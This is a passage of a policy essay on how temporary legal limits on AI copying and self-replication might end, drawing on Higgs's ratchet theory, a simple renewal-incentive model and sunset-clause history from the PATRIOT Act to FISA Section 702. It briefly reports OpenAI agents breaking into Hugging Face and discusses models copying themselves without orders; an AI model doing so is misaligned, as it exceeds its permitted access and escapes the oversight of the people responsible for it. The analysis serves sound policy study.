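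| Khanna's planned bill | Self-improving AI | Yes | Federal guardrails and an agency's approval | A new agency | Ban stays |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Use of untested systems; the most dangerous systems | Not stated | Independent testing, for systems outside the ban | Independent testers | Untested systems stay out of use |

In every row, the limit stays in place if nobody acts. If the danger is as bad as the sponsors think, this is the right default, because Congress could not release a dangerous system by failing to vote. But it also means that solving alignment would not by itself end a limit. Someone would have to notice, have the authority to end the limit and want to use it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company that most wanted to restart would be the one that had just lost control of its model, while its competitors would be gaining its customers. A pause on the whole industry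 would at least give all the large companies a shared interest in ending it.

A limit that lasts "until safeguards exist" does not specify what must be shown, to whom, or by when, so a senator and a chief executive could argue for years about whether the safeguards were good enough without either being wrong. A law could instead require the department to report by 1 January 2029 whether the models it has tested start copies of themselves without an order, and end the limit if they do not. The test might be a poor one, and Finke's question of which conditions should count would remain, but a company would know what it had to show and to whom. If the department missed the date, the company could ask a court to make it report.

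Different proposals already contain parts of a clause for ending limits on AI. The Statement on Superintelligence requires certain findings but doesn't name a body to make them. Khanna's proposal requires a body's approval but sets no date or test. The Kill Switch Act sets exact deadlines, in hours and days, for the company's appeal and the Secretary's reply, but after those the order can continue indefinitely.

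Drafters have reasons to leave out an end date. If alignment takes decades, a limit that had to be renewed every three years would give its opponents repeated chances to end it, and companies could plan to wait it out. A drafter who chose 2029 would also be guessing, because nobody knows how to finish the research. These are good arguments against automatic expiry, but they are much weaker against a deadline for a report, because the limit would stay in place if the report found that the models were still unsafe.

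Drafters do set fixed terms when they are more confident about how long they need. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposes a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations. The period would restrict regulators, and anyone who wanted to extend the restriction beyond three years would have to make the case again.

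## Why temporary powers outlast their reasons

Most of the proposed limits on AI would stay in force until an official or a legislature chose to end them. The long history of emergency powers shows how officials and legislatures have handled similar choices. The best-known account is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government extended its authority in the twentieth century largely during crises, above all the two world wars and the Great Depression, and usually gave back only part of what it had taken.

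### Higgs's ratchet

Higgs breaks each episode into five stages, which Coyne (2024) summarises in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*. In ordinary times, government grows at a steady rate (pre-crisis normality). A crisis hits, citizens call on officials to act, and the government's powers jump (expansion). They stay at their peak for a while (maturity). Once the crisis wanes, officials give up some of these powers (retrenchment). Ordinary growth then resumes, but from a higher level than the government would have reached without the crisis (post-crisis normality).

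The last stage compares staffing after the crisis with what it would have been without the crisis, which may be higher than it was before. Suppose a country employs 100 computer inspectors and adds ten a year. An AI outbreak leads it to increase the number to 1,000, and five years after the outbreak began it cuts back to 400. Without the outbreak it would have had 150, so the ratchet accounts for 250 of the inspectors. If the country had cut back to 150, there would be no ratchet, although it would still have more inspectors than before the outbreak. Higgs also requires the gap to last indefinitely, presumably until the next crisis. If the inspectorate grew more slowly afterwards and returned to its old path, the outbreak would have caused only a temporary increase.

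Higgs separates the size of government from its scope, the range of decisions over which it has authority, and he thinks scope is the better measure of government growth. Hiring more soldiers at market wages expands what a government already does, while drafting them gives it a new authority over its citizens. A copying limit mostly expands scope. It gives the state considerable new power to fix how many instances a company runs, even if only a dozen people enforce it, so Higgs would distrust a count of inspectors as a measure of that power.

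Higgs begins his explanation of the expansion stage by observing that few people outside government know enough during an emergency to judge what it requires. They want quick action and tolerate less debate, so officials can follow their own preferences more freely than usual. But officials still need the public to comply, and people comply less willingly as the burden on them grows. Because people react only to the burdens they notice, Higgs argues, governments have a motive to take resources by command instead of paying for them. A draft makes an army look cheap because the draftees bear much of the burden, in low pay and danger, and that burden never appears in a budget.

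The harm from a copying limit would be even harder to see, because the limit takes away nothing that people already have. A clinic that could have run fifty more instances of a diagnostic model would find no charge for the limit in its accounts, and its patients would not know that they waited longer because of it.

Higgs thinks retrenchment falls short mainly because the crisis changes what people believe government should do. *National Emergency and the Erosion of Private Property Rights* (Higgs and Twight, 1987) describes how this happens. Officials get better at running the controls. Opponents who warned of tyranny lose credibility when the government fixes the price of wheat but leaves the churches alone. Some people build careers inside the controlled economy and come to think well of it, while others get used to it. Coyne notes that repealing some of the measures also reassures the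 public that government retreats, which can make the remaining measures easier to accept. If a country had capped AI copies after an outbreak, for example, dropping the cap might allow the register and the inspectors to survive.

The First World War is a good test because the U.S. government took so much power. Higgs and Twight list its takeovers of railroads, ocean shipping, telephones and telegraphs, its price controls on dozens of commodities, and its conscription of nearly three million men. By their own account, most private rights returned after the war. Taxes stayed higher, the government kept some ships, and its War Finance Corporation lent intermittently until 1925, but these remnants were modest compared with what the government gave up.

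The better evidence that temporary powers outlast their reasons comes from later crises. In 1918 President Wilson's government set up a National War Labor Board and backed collective bargaining to keep strikes from crippling the war effort. When Roosevelt's government designed an emergency recovery programme for industry in 1933, it brought back Wilson's labour provisions. Politicians who remembered the war economy believed that similar controls could beat the Depression. A power can therefore lapse and still leave behind a template and people who know how to use it. A government that had once capped AI copies would probably find a second cap much easier to impose. That would be useful if the danger returned, but it would also make it easier to impose a cap that wasn't needed.

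### Does the ratchet have a mechanism?

After the September 11 attacks, civil libertarians argued that American courts should not defer to the president during emergencies, partly because powers conceded in a crisis are never fully given back. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors then at the University of Chicago, reply that this theory lacks a mechanism to let powers rise and then prevent them from falling. They argue that a legislature that can pass a law can repeal it. They also find it implausible that people would agree to emergency measures without foreseeing that the measures might stay.

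They add that some trends blamed on emergencies, such as the rise of executive power, more plausibly come from long-term changes in technology and population, and that believers in the ratchet ignore possible trends the other way, such as the growth of individual rights. Higgs can partly answer this, because he never claimed that all government growth comes from crises, and his definition subtracts the growth that would have happened anyway. But nobody can observe how a country would have developed without a war, so any estimate of a ratchet's size depends on a guess.

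A harder objection to answer is that people may support security measures after an attack because they have weighed the costs and benefits again with better information. Posner and Vermeule (2004) discuss this possibility in a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet. What Higgs calls a change of ideology could then be learning. Higgs and Twight treat minimum wage laws as an erosion of private rights, but a reader who thinks such laws are wise will see the same history as a country learning something useful. Similarly, if an outbreak of self-replicating AI taught people that copying was more dangerous than they had supposed, they might be right to want a limit that stayed in force for decades.

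A power's persistence does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. Asking the same about a copying limit requires a standard for when it should end and an explanation of why the people in charge would fail to meet that standard.

### What the evidence from many countries shows

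While Higgs studied one country, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compare many in *State of Emergency*, which analyses the emergency provisions in constitutions, the rules on who may declare an emergency, when, and what powers follow. About nine in ten constitutions contain such provisions. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019, and 99 were in one at the beginning of May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

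Constitutional emergency provisions vary a great deal, even within one country. Some American state constitutions give the executive substantial extra power in an emergency, while the Texas constitution gives none. Bjørnskov and Voigt also find that a constitution's text is often a poor guide to what a government does. After terrorist attacks, governments curtail media freedom even where the constitution protects it. Bjørnskov and Voigt classify an emergency as unconstitutional if, for example, it runs past the constitution's maximum term, so a time limit does not guarantee that an emergency ends on time.

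They find that countries take longer to return to their previous condition when a declaration gives the executive substantially more power. This fits Higgs's suspicion that officials have interests of their own. Those interests may help explain the delay, since an official who enjoys a power has a reason to keep it.

The figures are less informative about how long emergency powers last. A country that declared a ten-day flood emergency and one that spent ten years under martial law each count once among the 137, and the figure of 99 describes a single point in time. A country's condition can also recover while the law remains in force, or the law can end before the country recovers. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that executive decrees can substitute for declared emergencies, so a government could formally end an emergency and continue to rule by decree. The slower recovery also doesn't prove that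 greater powers cause the delay, because countries that give their executives more power may have weaker courts or may use those powers in worse emergencies.

They also deliberately leave out ordinary statutes, because a legislature can change these quickly in an emergency. A copying limit would most likely be an ordinary statute, so their results are better evidence about officials' incentives, which should be similar under either kind of law, than about how long an AI law would last.

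### A small model of renewal

Let p be the chance that lifting a limit leads to serious harm over the next year, H the size of that harm, and C the yearly loss the limit causes to everyone it affects. Society should lift the limit when the expected harm, p × H, is less than C.

The official who decides on renewal faces different stakes. Lifting the limit carries a probability p of harm, for which the official would take the blame, B. If the limit stays, the official bears only a part, c, of the burden it imposes, through complaints, lobbying and lost votes. The official therefore renews the limit when p × B exceeds c.

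Suppose that H and B are both 1,000, C is 5 and c is 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Society should lift the limit once p falls below C/H, or 0.005, but the official lifts it only once p falls below c/B, or 0.0001, which is fifty times lower. At a p of 0.001, the limit prevents one unit of expected harm a year but imposes a burden of five units, so society would be better off without it. The official still renews it, because one unit of expected blame outweighs a tenth of a unit of complaint.

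How long the limit outlasts its reason depends on how quickly p falls. If safety research halved the danger every year, p would take about five and a half years to drop from society's threshold of 0.005 to the official's threshold of 0.0001. If research stalled with p at 0.001, the official would keep renewing the limit forever. Meeting the official's threshold also takes far more evidence. If p were, very crudely, just the rate at which a system failed independent trials, it would take about 600 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that p was below 0.005, and about 30,000 to show that it was below 0.0001.

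This supplies the kind of mechanism Posner and Vermeule asked for, and it does not depend on the public being foolish. Suppose p is 0.1 in the year of the crisis. The limit then prevents 100 units of expected harm and imposes a loss of 5. A citizen who knew that officials would keep it five and a half years too long would expect to lose at most 28 units from the delay, so she would still vote for it. She would be right to do so, even though she would also be right to resent the limit later for outlasting its purpose.

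Changing one number at a time shows how much depends on who feels what. A higher threshold means that the limit ends sooner.

| Change to the example | Society should lift below | Official lifts below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.0001 | Fifty times too cautious |
| Nobody complains to the official (c = 0) | 0.005 | 0 | Limit never ends |
| A strong lobby complains (c = 10) | 0.005 | 0.01 | Twice too lax |
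| The limit costs society more (C = 10) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | A hundred times too cautious |
| The harm is a catastrophe (H = 1,000,000) | 0.000005 | 0.0001 | Twenty times too lax |

The last row weakens the case for expecting AI limits to last too long. An official can lose a career only once, so blame does not grow in proportion to the harm. If lifting a limit risked millions of deaths, the official might be too willing to lift it, and a limit that lasted longer than officials wanted could be a good thing. People who think misaligned AI might cause human extinction should therefore worry more about a limit ending early than about it becoming permanent. The exception is a limit whose burdens never reach the official. In that case c is zero, and the official keeps the limit however large or small the harm from lifting it would be.

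The model leaves out at least two important things. It has no term for the pleasure or usefulness of holding power, which Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding suggests is real. If keeping the power were worth 0.1 to the official, that would cancel c, and the official would renew the limit even with no danger. The model also treats c as fixed, but voters can raise it. People who have spent months under a curfew complain and vote, and a government that ignores them may lose office. So in a working democracy the gap should be much smaller for restrictions that most voters feel, which may be one reason so many wartime controls were lifted.

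Wartime conscription shows how a restriction can last when it falls on people with less influence. Higgs and Twight note that the Selective Service Act of 1948 carried the draft into peacetime. Many of the young men it covered could not vote, since the voting age in most states was then 21. The draft lasted until 1973, by which time the Vietnam War had made its burdens very hard to hide.

However, a measure can end quickly even when the people it harms have little political influence. During the Second World War the American government confined about 110,000 people of Japanese descent, two-thirds of them citizens, who had almost no such influence. Yet the last of the relocation camps closed in 1946. The government had to pay to guard and feed the people it held, and in December 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not go on detaining citizens it conceded were loyal. The end of the war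 also removed the official reason so completely that even a very timid official would have struggled to argue for renewal. A limit on AI copying would have no comparable event to remove its reason.

### Which copying limits would last

A rule against self-replication and a cap on copies that humans order would put very different pressures on the official.

Under a cap on human-ordered copies, a company loses a sale for every instance it may not run. Its managers know roughly what the limit costs them, and they can hire lobbyists, fund campaigns and warn about jobs. Hospitals and schools that want the service may join them. This pressure raises c, possibly far above the official's natural share of the cost, as in the table's strong-lobby row. Officials would then be tempted to lift the cap before it was safe.

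A rule against self-replication leaves the company's main business alone, and the company loses only the convenience of not having to ask a human. The remaining party is the AI systems, which have no vote, money or standing in court. If they have interests in copying themselves, those interests belong in C, the limit's full cost, but they add nothing to c. Recognising the moral status of AIs would therefore make the official's error larger without correcting it, unless somebody had the job of speaking for them.

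In practice the line between the two rules would move, because companies that sell swarms of sub-agents, such as the maker of Kimi K2.5, would probably ask regulators to treat a user's consent to a task as consent to the copies. If regulators agreed, the rule would cover only copying that no human had requested even indirectly, and these companies, its last influential opponents, would have little reason to fight it.

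This resembles the partial retreat that Coyne describes, but the effect is stronger because a concession to the companies both reassures the public and removes the opposition to whatever is left of the rule. The remaining rule might be sensible, since copying that nobody asked for is the most dangerous kind, but it would stay in place for political reasons. Even if a laboratory showed that a model was aligned, the official would have nothing to gain by letting it copy itself.

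Fear of blame also gives officials a reason to keep a temporary rule. If an official exempted a model from the rule and it then copied itself across a banking network, reporters could trace the decision to that official. But if the rule stayed and a thief stole the weights and ran them abroad, most people would blame the thief.

The cost of enforcing a limit on AI self-replication could end it in practice. Inspectors would have to look for unauthorised copies, which gets harder if small models can run on household devices. A government might cut the inspectors' budget long before it repealed the rule. The rule would then remain law but go unenforced, and a later government could use it against a company it disliked.

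### Limits that AI companies ended themselves

By contrast, limits in the AI industry have mostly ended or loosened quickly, though the record is short. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. On 18 August it announced that the pause had lasted two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

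Anthropic loosened a promise before any such incident. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

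Both companies were deciding about limits on themselves. A company that pauses loses sales and perhaps its place in the race, so it bears nearly all of the cost, but much of any harm from resuming would fall on strangers. Suppose, using the earlier illustrative numbers, that the company bears 4 of the 5 units of cost and would suffer 200 of the 1,000 units of harm. It would resume at any p below 0.02, four times society's threshold. Competition makes this worse. If a rival would cause half the same harm anyway, the pause prevents only 100 of the units that the company cares about, and its threshold doubles to 0.04. That is roughly the logic of Anthropic's condition about a competitor's lead, which is not unreasonable for a single company, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if the others carry on.

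Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the limits ended too soon. Two weeks may have been long enough to fix the particular fault. But in September, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI said it would again pause training of its most capable models and resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A second pause within weeks suggests that the first had not dealt with the whole problem, though the company might equally have been reacting to a new one. In both cases OpenAI alone judged when to restart.

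The episodes are also weak evidence of what a government would do. They come from two companies in a single year and concern training, which a company must stop at its own expense. Neither company gave up a limit on self-replication. Still, the comparison suggests that "temporary limits become permanent" is too simple a rule. The same kind of promise can expire in two weeks or last for decades, depending on whether the person who decides also bears the expense.

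The conclusion about copying is an inference from the model and these few cases, and nobody has yet tested it on an AI law. A limit is likely to outlast its reason when it burdens people who cannot put pressure on whoever decides whether to lift it, and when the decider would be blamed for lifting it. A ban on self-replication fits that description almost perfectly once companies have secured the right to order their own copies. A cap on human-ordered copies fits it badly, because the companies it restricts can put pressure on officials. If a law imposed both limits temporarily, the cap could therefore end before alignment had been verified, while the ban could survive long after.

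## Expiry dates and renewal votes

A sunset clause ends a limit on a set date unless its supporters win a new decision to keep it, whereas current AI proposals leave limits in place until someone acts to remove them. Expiry dates can help remove limits that are no longer needed, but they don't do so reliably. Some laws with expiry dates have lasted for decades, while others have lapsed when most of the legislature still wanted them in some form. Much of the difference comes from how the drafters wrote the clause, and some from what else legislators were fighting about when the law was due to expire.

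### From enactment to lapse

A parliament might cap the number of copies of an AI system that a company may run, and have the cap expire after two years. The drafters choose the length of the term, whether the register of copies and the inspectorate expire with the cap, and who may extend the cap and for how long. Scotland's first coronavirus law let its parliament extend most of the measures twice, by six months each time, which Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) described as an absolute limit of 18 months. In 2021, however, the Scottish Parliament passed a new law that moved the expiry date to March 2022.

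As the expiry date approaches, the inspectors prepare a case for keeping the cap and the companies one against it. Legislators who care little about AI can ask for something in return from whoever badly wants a bill passed. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, cite the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar's argument that sunsets let legislators extract concessions from interest groups that fear losing a favoured policy.

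A sunset clause may lead to a review of how the cap has worked, but it doesn't guarantee a proper one. Britain's anti-terrorism laws of the 2000s needed regular renewal by Parliament. As Prospect recounts, only four members of the House of Lords spoke in the 2003 debate on renewing the power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely, and one of them was the minister who had proposed the renewal. Thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements, in 2006. Parliamentary procedure often limited such debates to an hour and a half. Molloy (2021) argues in *Approach with Caution* that without effective review, sunset clauses can help emergency powers become normal, which is the outcome they are meant to prevent.

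A renewal vote can cover one provision or many. Suppose 60 of 100 members oppose the cap on copies, but nearly all want to keep the same law's power to shut down a rogue model. A separate vote on the cap would end it, but a single vote on the whole law would probably save it, because few members would give up the shutdown power to get rid of the cap.

If no renewal passes, the earlier law applies again, usually with exceptions for business already under way. For example, a cap might expire a month after a regulator orders a company to stop copying a model. Drafters have to decide in advance whether that order ends with the cap or stays in force for its full term.

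A conditional sunset makes a law's survival depend on a finding. In the version that Underhill and Ayres describe, a law expires unless an evaluation concludes that it has worked. Drafters must still decide what a favourable evaluation does. It can permit the legislature to renew the law, in which case the law still expires if the legislature deadlocks, or it can keep the law in force unless the legislature votes to end it. For a copying limit, the condition might be a test report showing that models still copy themselves without orders. If the report only permitted renewal, the limit on a dangerous model could lapse because Congress was busy with a budget.

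### When renewal is only a formality

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 has an expiry rule, but renewal is so easy that the rule has little effect. Declaring a national emergency lets the president use special powers in many other statutes. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. The president can therefore renew these powers without a vote and without having to prove anything.

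The National Emergencies Act required each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. It let the two houses end one by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. Then in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about deportation, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights without presenting its decision to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency had taken only a simple majority in each house, but it now takes two-thirds of both if the president objects. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him, with 248 votes to 181, or 58%.

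Congress has ended a national emergency by resolution once, in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency. He had already planned to end it a month later.

President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since. Around fifty national emergencies were in force in 2025, most of them the legal basis for economic sanctions. The United States still has serious quarrels with Iran, and a president might well win a vote to keep the sanctions. But no president has needed a vote to renew an emergency, so nobody knows which of the fifty would survive one.

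Ireland does hold a vote, with much the same result. After a car bomb killed 29 people in Omagh in August 1998, its parliament passed the Offences against the State (Amendment) Act, which among other things lets courts draw conclusions from a suspect's silence and lets police hold some suspects for longer. Most of its provisions were to lapse in June 2000 unless both houses passed a resolution to continue them. The houses have passed one every year from 2000 to at least 2025, after receiving a minister's report on how often the police used each provision. They kept doing so after an independent review group recommended in 2023 that the government replace all the Offences against the State Acts.

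A limit that is likely to pass each renewal vote can still be unlikely to last. If a limit comes up for renewal every year and passes each time with probability 0.95, its chance of surviving 20 renewals is 0.95^20, or 36%. At 0.99, the chance is 82%. Ireland's unbroken run of 26 renewals would have happened about 26% of the time at 0.95 and 77% of the time at 0.99, so it fits the higher figure better. But the run is weak evidence about sunset clauses in general, since people write about Ireland's law because it survived.

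The arithmetic treats every vote as an independent draw with fixed odds, which roughly describes routine renewals. A good clause would make renewal more likely while the danger lasts. Suppose models remain unsafe for five years. If renewal passes with probability 0.99 while they are unsafe and 0.5 afterwards, the limit has a 95% chance of lasting through the five years, and it then survives one more renewal on average. If the probability is always 0.95, the limit has only a 77% chance of lasting through the five years, but if it does, it survives another 19 renewals on average. Making renewal uniformly harder would reduce how long the limit outlasts the danger, but would also make it more likely to lapse while models are still unsafe.

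### Rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed a way to make renewal less likely over time in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which he wrote with terrorist attacks in mind. After an attack, the president could act alone for a week or so, until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the legislature, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman called this a "supermajoritarian escalator".

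A copying limit supported by 65% of legislators would pass the first vote and the 60% vote but fail at 70%, so it would end a little over four months after the crisis began, even if its support never fell. Ackerman argues that a real and continuing danger will persuade people across the parties, while a power that benefits only the governing party will not. A president who knows he will soon need the opposition's votes also has a reason to use the power carefully from the start.

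The PATRIOT Act votes give some idea of how strict the test would be. The US House of Representatives passed the act, which widened surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks, by 357 votes to 66 in October 2001, or 84%. In December 2005 it voted for renewal by 251 to 174, or 59%. Under Ackerman's scheme the law would have needed 80% by then, and the vote would have fallen short of even the 60% threshold. Members might have voted differently if they had known that the law would otherwise end.

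South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, and the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months at a time, by a majority the first time and by 60% after that. During the pandemic, the government instead declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute, and a minister extended it monthly for two years without a vote in the Assembly. The government may have had other reasons for preferring the statute, but a strict rule on one kind of power gives officials a reason to use another, much as Bjørnskov and Voigt found with decrees.

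The main problem with applying Ackerman's scheme to AI is that it assumes dangers fade, while the danger from copying may grow as small models improve. By the fourth extension, 21 of 100 senators could end the limit, so a company that wanted it gone would need to win over only those 21, compared with about 50 under a simple majority. Someone who thinks misaligned copies could kill millions of people would be unwise to accept the scheme unless the higher majorities applied only after testers had reported that the danger was falling. The scheme is better suited to the parts of a law that resemble Ackerman's own subject, such as a minister's power to search data centres without a warrant.

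### Clauses that took effect

The PATRIOT Act shows how a sunset can reduce a set of powers slowly and incompletely. According to Prospect, 16 of its sections were to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two new expiry dates. Those two covered wiretaps that follow a suspect between devices and orders for business records. Congress also set a new expiry date for a 2004 provision on suspects with no known link to a foreign group. It extended all three several times. They lapsed for a day or two in June 2015, until Congress restored them in the USA Freedom Act, which also ended bulk collection of Americans' phone records under the business-records power.

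All three lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress has not restored them. The House and Senate each passed an extension, but the texts differed and President Trump threatened a veto. The government could still use the powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse. After more than 18 years, the sunset had ended 2 of the original 16 provisions, having earlier removed the most controversial use of one of them. Any legislator who voted for the law in 2001 because it was temporary had some reason to feel cheated.

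Canada's clause worked much faster. Its Anti-terrorism Act of December 2001 let judges compel people to answer questions about terrorism and let police arrest people to prevent an attack. Both powers would expire after five years unless both houses of Parliament voted to extend them. Prospect reports that the Conservative government asked for another three years in February 2007 and lost because the other parties voted against it, including the Liberals, who had been in government when the Act passed. The powers lapsed on 1 March 2007. In 2013 a Conservative government, which by then had a majority, restored both powers with a new five-year expiry date. The final vote came days after the Boston Marathon bombing.

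The expiry had a real effect, since the government went six years without the powers and had to argue its case again to get them back. But the powers lapsed in 2007 and returned in 2013 at least partly because control of Parliament had changed. Party politics also affected renewal in Israel, where a temporary law of 2003 stopped most Palestinians from the occupied territories from living in Israel with an Israeli spouse. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, kept renewing the law until July 2021, when a vote to extend it tied 59 to 59. Opposition members who favoured the law had voted against the extension to embarrass a new government, and the Knesset passed the law again in March 2022.

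The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 came closest to a textbook sunset clause. According to Prospect, most of the Act would expire after two years, but ministers could end particular provisions earlier or extend them by up to six months at a time, and the House of Commons would consider the Act every six months. If the Commons voted against keeping the temporary provisions, ministers had 21 days to end them. MPs approved them each time, by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and 484 to 76 in March 2021. They had to accept or reject all the temporary provisions together, so an MP could not vote against the powers to detain infectious people without also voting against sick pay. Ministers ended some provisions early, most of the rest expired in March 2022, and a few got another six months.

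The expiry of the Coronavirus Act only partly explains why restrictions ended. England's lockdown rules rested mostly on a 1984 public health law that has no expiry date, so MPs could have ended the Act in 2020 without lifting the stay-at-home rules. A sunset clause on an AI copying limit would likewise have little effect if a regulator could impose the same limit under export controls or product safety law.

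### What happened to Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the most recent test of an expiry date. It lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect the messages of Americans in contact with those targets, and the FBI can search those messages. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and has set a new one at each renewal.

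In 2026 legislators disagreed about whether the FBI should need a warrant for those searches, and Congress passed only short extensions, the last for 45 days. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until April 2029, attached to an unrelated bill that would have barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate declined to take up the bill by 47 votes to 52, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* recounts.

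The two parties were close to agreeing on another extension of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee told Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (*FISA*, 2026). Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to extend the powers while he was the choice. *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the House rejected a temporary extension by 198 votes to 218, with 19 Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats. Section 702 expired on 12 June. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that every other section in the same title of the Act ended with it. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* reports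 that Congress had not missed the deadline before in nearly two decades.

Collection continued after the law lapsed because a special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the statute lets agencies continue until the current approval runs out. The court last approved it in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that companies must still hand over data and risk fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected, but warned that companies might start to refuse. Congress had not restored the law by 4 December.

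The expiry date seems to have disciplined the FBI at times. Its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Congress renewed the law in 2024 and wrote the FBI's approval procedures into it. The bureau had strong reasons to show restraint before the renewal, though it also faced pressure from public criticism and court rulings.

Legislators have had to consider the renewal without a key piece of evidence, a court ruling from March. In it, the court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the 2024 law requires. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary but had published neither by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Two Democratic senators accused it of keeping Congress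 uninformed to secure a renewal. The agency that wants a power renewed usually has the best evidence about how it has used that power. Under a limit on AI replication, regulators would have this advantage on how inspections had gone, and companies would have it on how their own models had behaved.

The next vote on Section 702 may be on a larger bill that includes it. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thinks renewal can pass this year only that way, and some Republicans favour attaching it to the annual defence bill. Campaigners for a warrant requirement object that members would then have to choose between funding defence and ending warrantless searches. Trump has tied the renewal to his elections bill.

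Section 702 lapsed because of a dispute over an appointment, although members of both parties wanted to renew it. A rule against AI self-replication could lapse the same way, with much worse results if models could by then spread unaided. Collection under Section 702 did not have to end as soon as the law lapsed, and a similar delay could partly solve this problem. A copying limit could stay in force for nine months after a missed vote, which would give legislators time to settle an unrelated dispute. But the delay would also make renewal less urgent. Six months after Section 702 lapsed, with collection almost unaffected, Congress had still not acted.

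### How often temporary laws end

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often sunsets work, because lawyers and journalists write about the laws that people fought over. Bar-Siman-Tov's *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* summarises his study of laws passed by the Knesset. Temporary laws grew from 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset, which sat from 1949, to 15.41% in the nineteenth, which ended in 2015. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, contrary to the common belief that they almost never do. But some temporary laws, such as a one-year budget adjustment, serve a purpose that plainly ends, so their expiry is weak evidence of whether a surveillance power would expire. He also found little sign that legislators used temporary laws as experiments to learn from, the benefit theorists stress most.

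American states have used sunsets since the 1970s mainly to review their own agencies. *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a study by Baugus and Bose for the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, describes four kinds. Some states review all agencies on a schedule, some only licensing and regulatory boards, some only selected agencies, and some whichever ones the legislature picks. Terms typically run from four to twelve years, and a review can end in renewal, renewal with changes, a merger or termination. In several of the states Baugus and Bose examined, most of the agencies and laws under review survived, although many were changed.

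Baugus and Bose conclude that legislatures use the reviews mainly to bargain. Part-time legislators know much less than the agencies they oversee, and the threat of closure makes an agency listen. On this view, a high renewal rate needn't mean that the reviews failed. A regulator of AI copying that expected a review might drop a pointless reporting rule beforehand and then be renewed. The agency has to believe the threat, though, and some states have stopped holding reviews. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey in which twelve states had given them up because of expense, lobbying and disappointing results.

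Jones and Quandt make a much stronger claim in a 2025 journal article, which Quandt summarises for another think tank, the Archbridge Institute. Using about 60 years of state data, they estimate that real GDP per person was about 27% higher, or roughly $9,000, within ten years of a state adopting sunset provisions. That is a very large effect for a procedure that mostly reviews boards and agencies. Quandt acknowledges in the summary that a few states drive the largest estimates, that some groups of states show smaller or even negative effects, and that the average shrinks meaningfully when the comparison leaves out states without a good match. Many states also adopted these laws within a few years of each other in the late 1970s, which makes it hard to separate the laws' effects from those of other changes at the time. Quandt is also chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which works on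 public policy. The 27% figure is not a sound basis for expecting sunset provisions to raise incomes.

Their finding about timing is more useful for AI. The gains come in the early review cycles and taper off about five years after adoption. Quandt suggests that agencies learn how to survive reviews, which then become routine. If copying limits follow the same pattern, the first renewal vote is the one most likely to end the limit. For example, a limit with an 80% chance of passing its first vote and a 99% chance of passing each later one has a 66% chance of surviving 20 renewals, and most of the risk comes from the first vote. Quandt recommends that governments always require an affirmative vote to continue a law, and that they measure outcomes so reviewers have evidence to assess. The National Emergencies Act requires neither an affirmative vote nor the measurement of outcomes.

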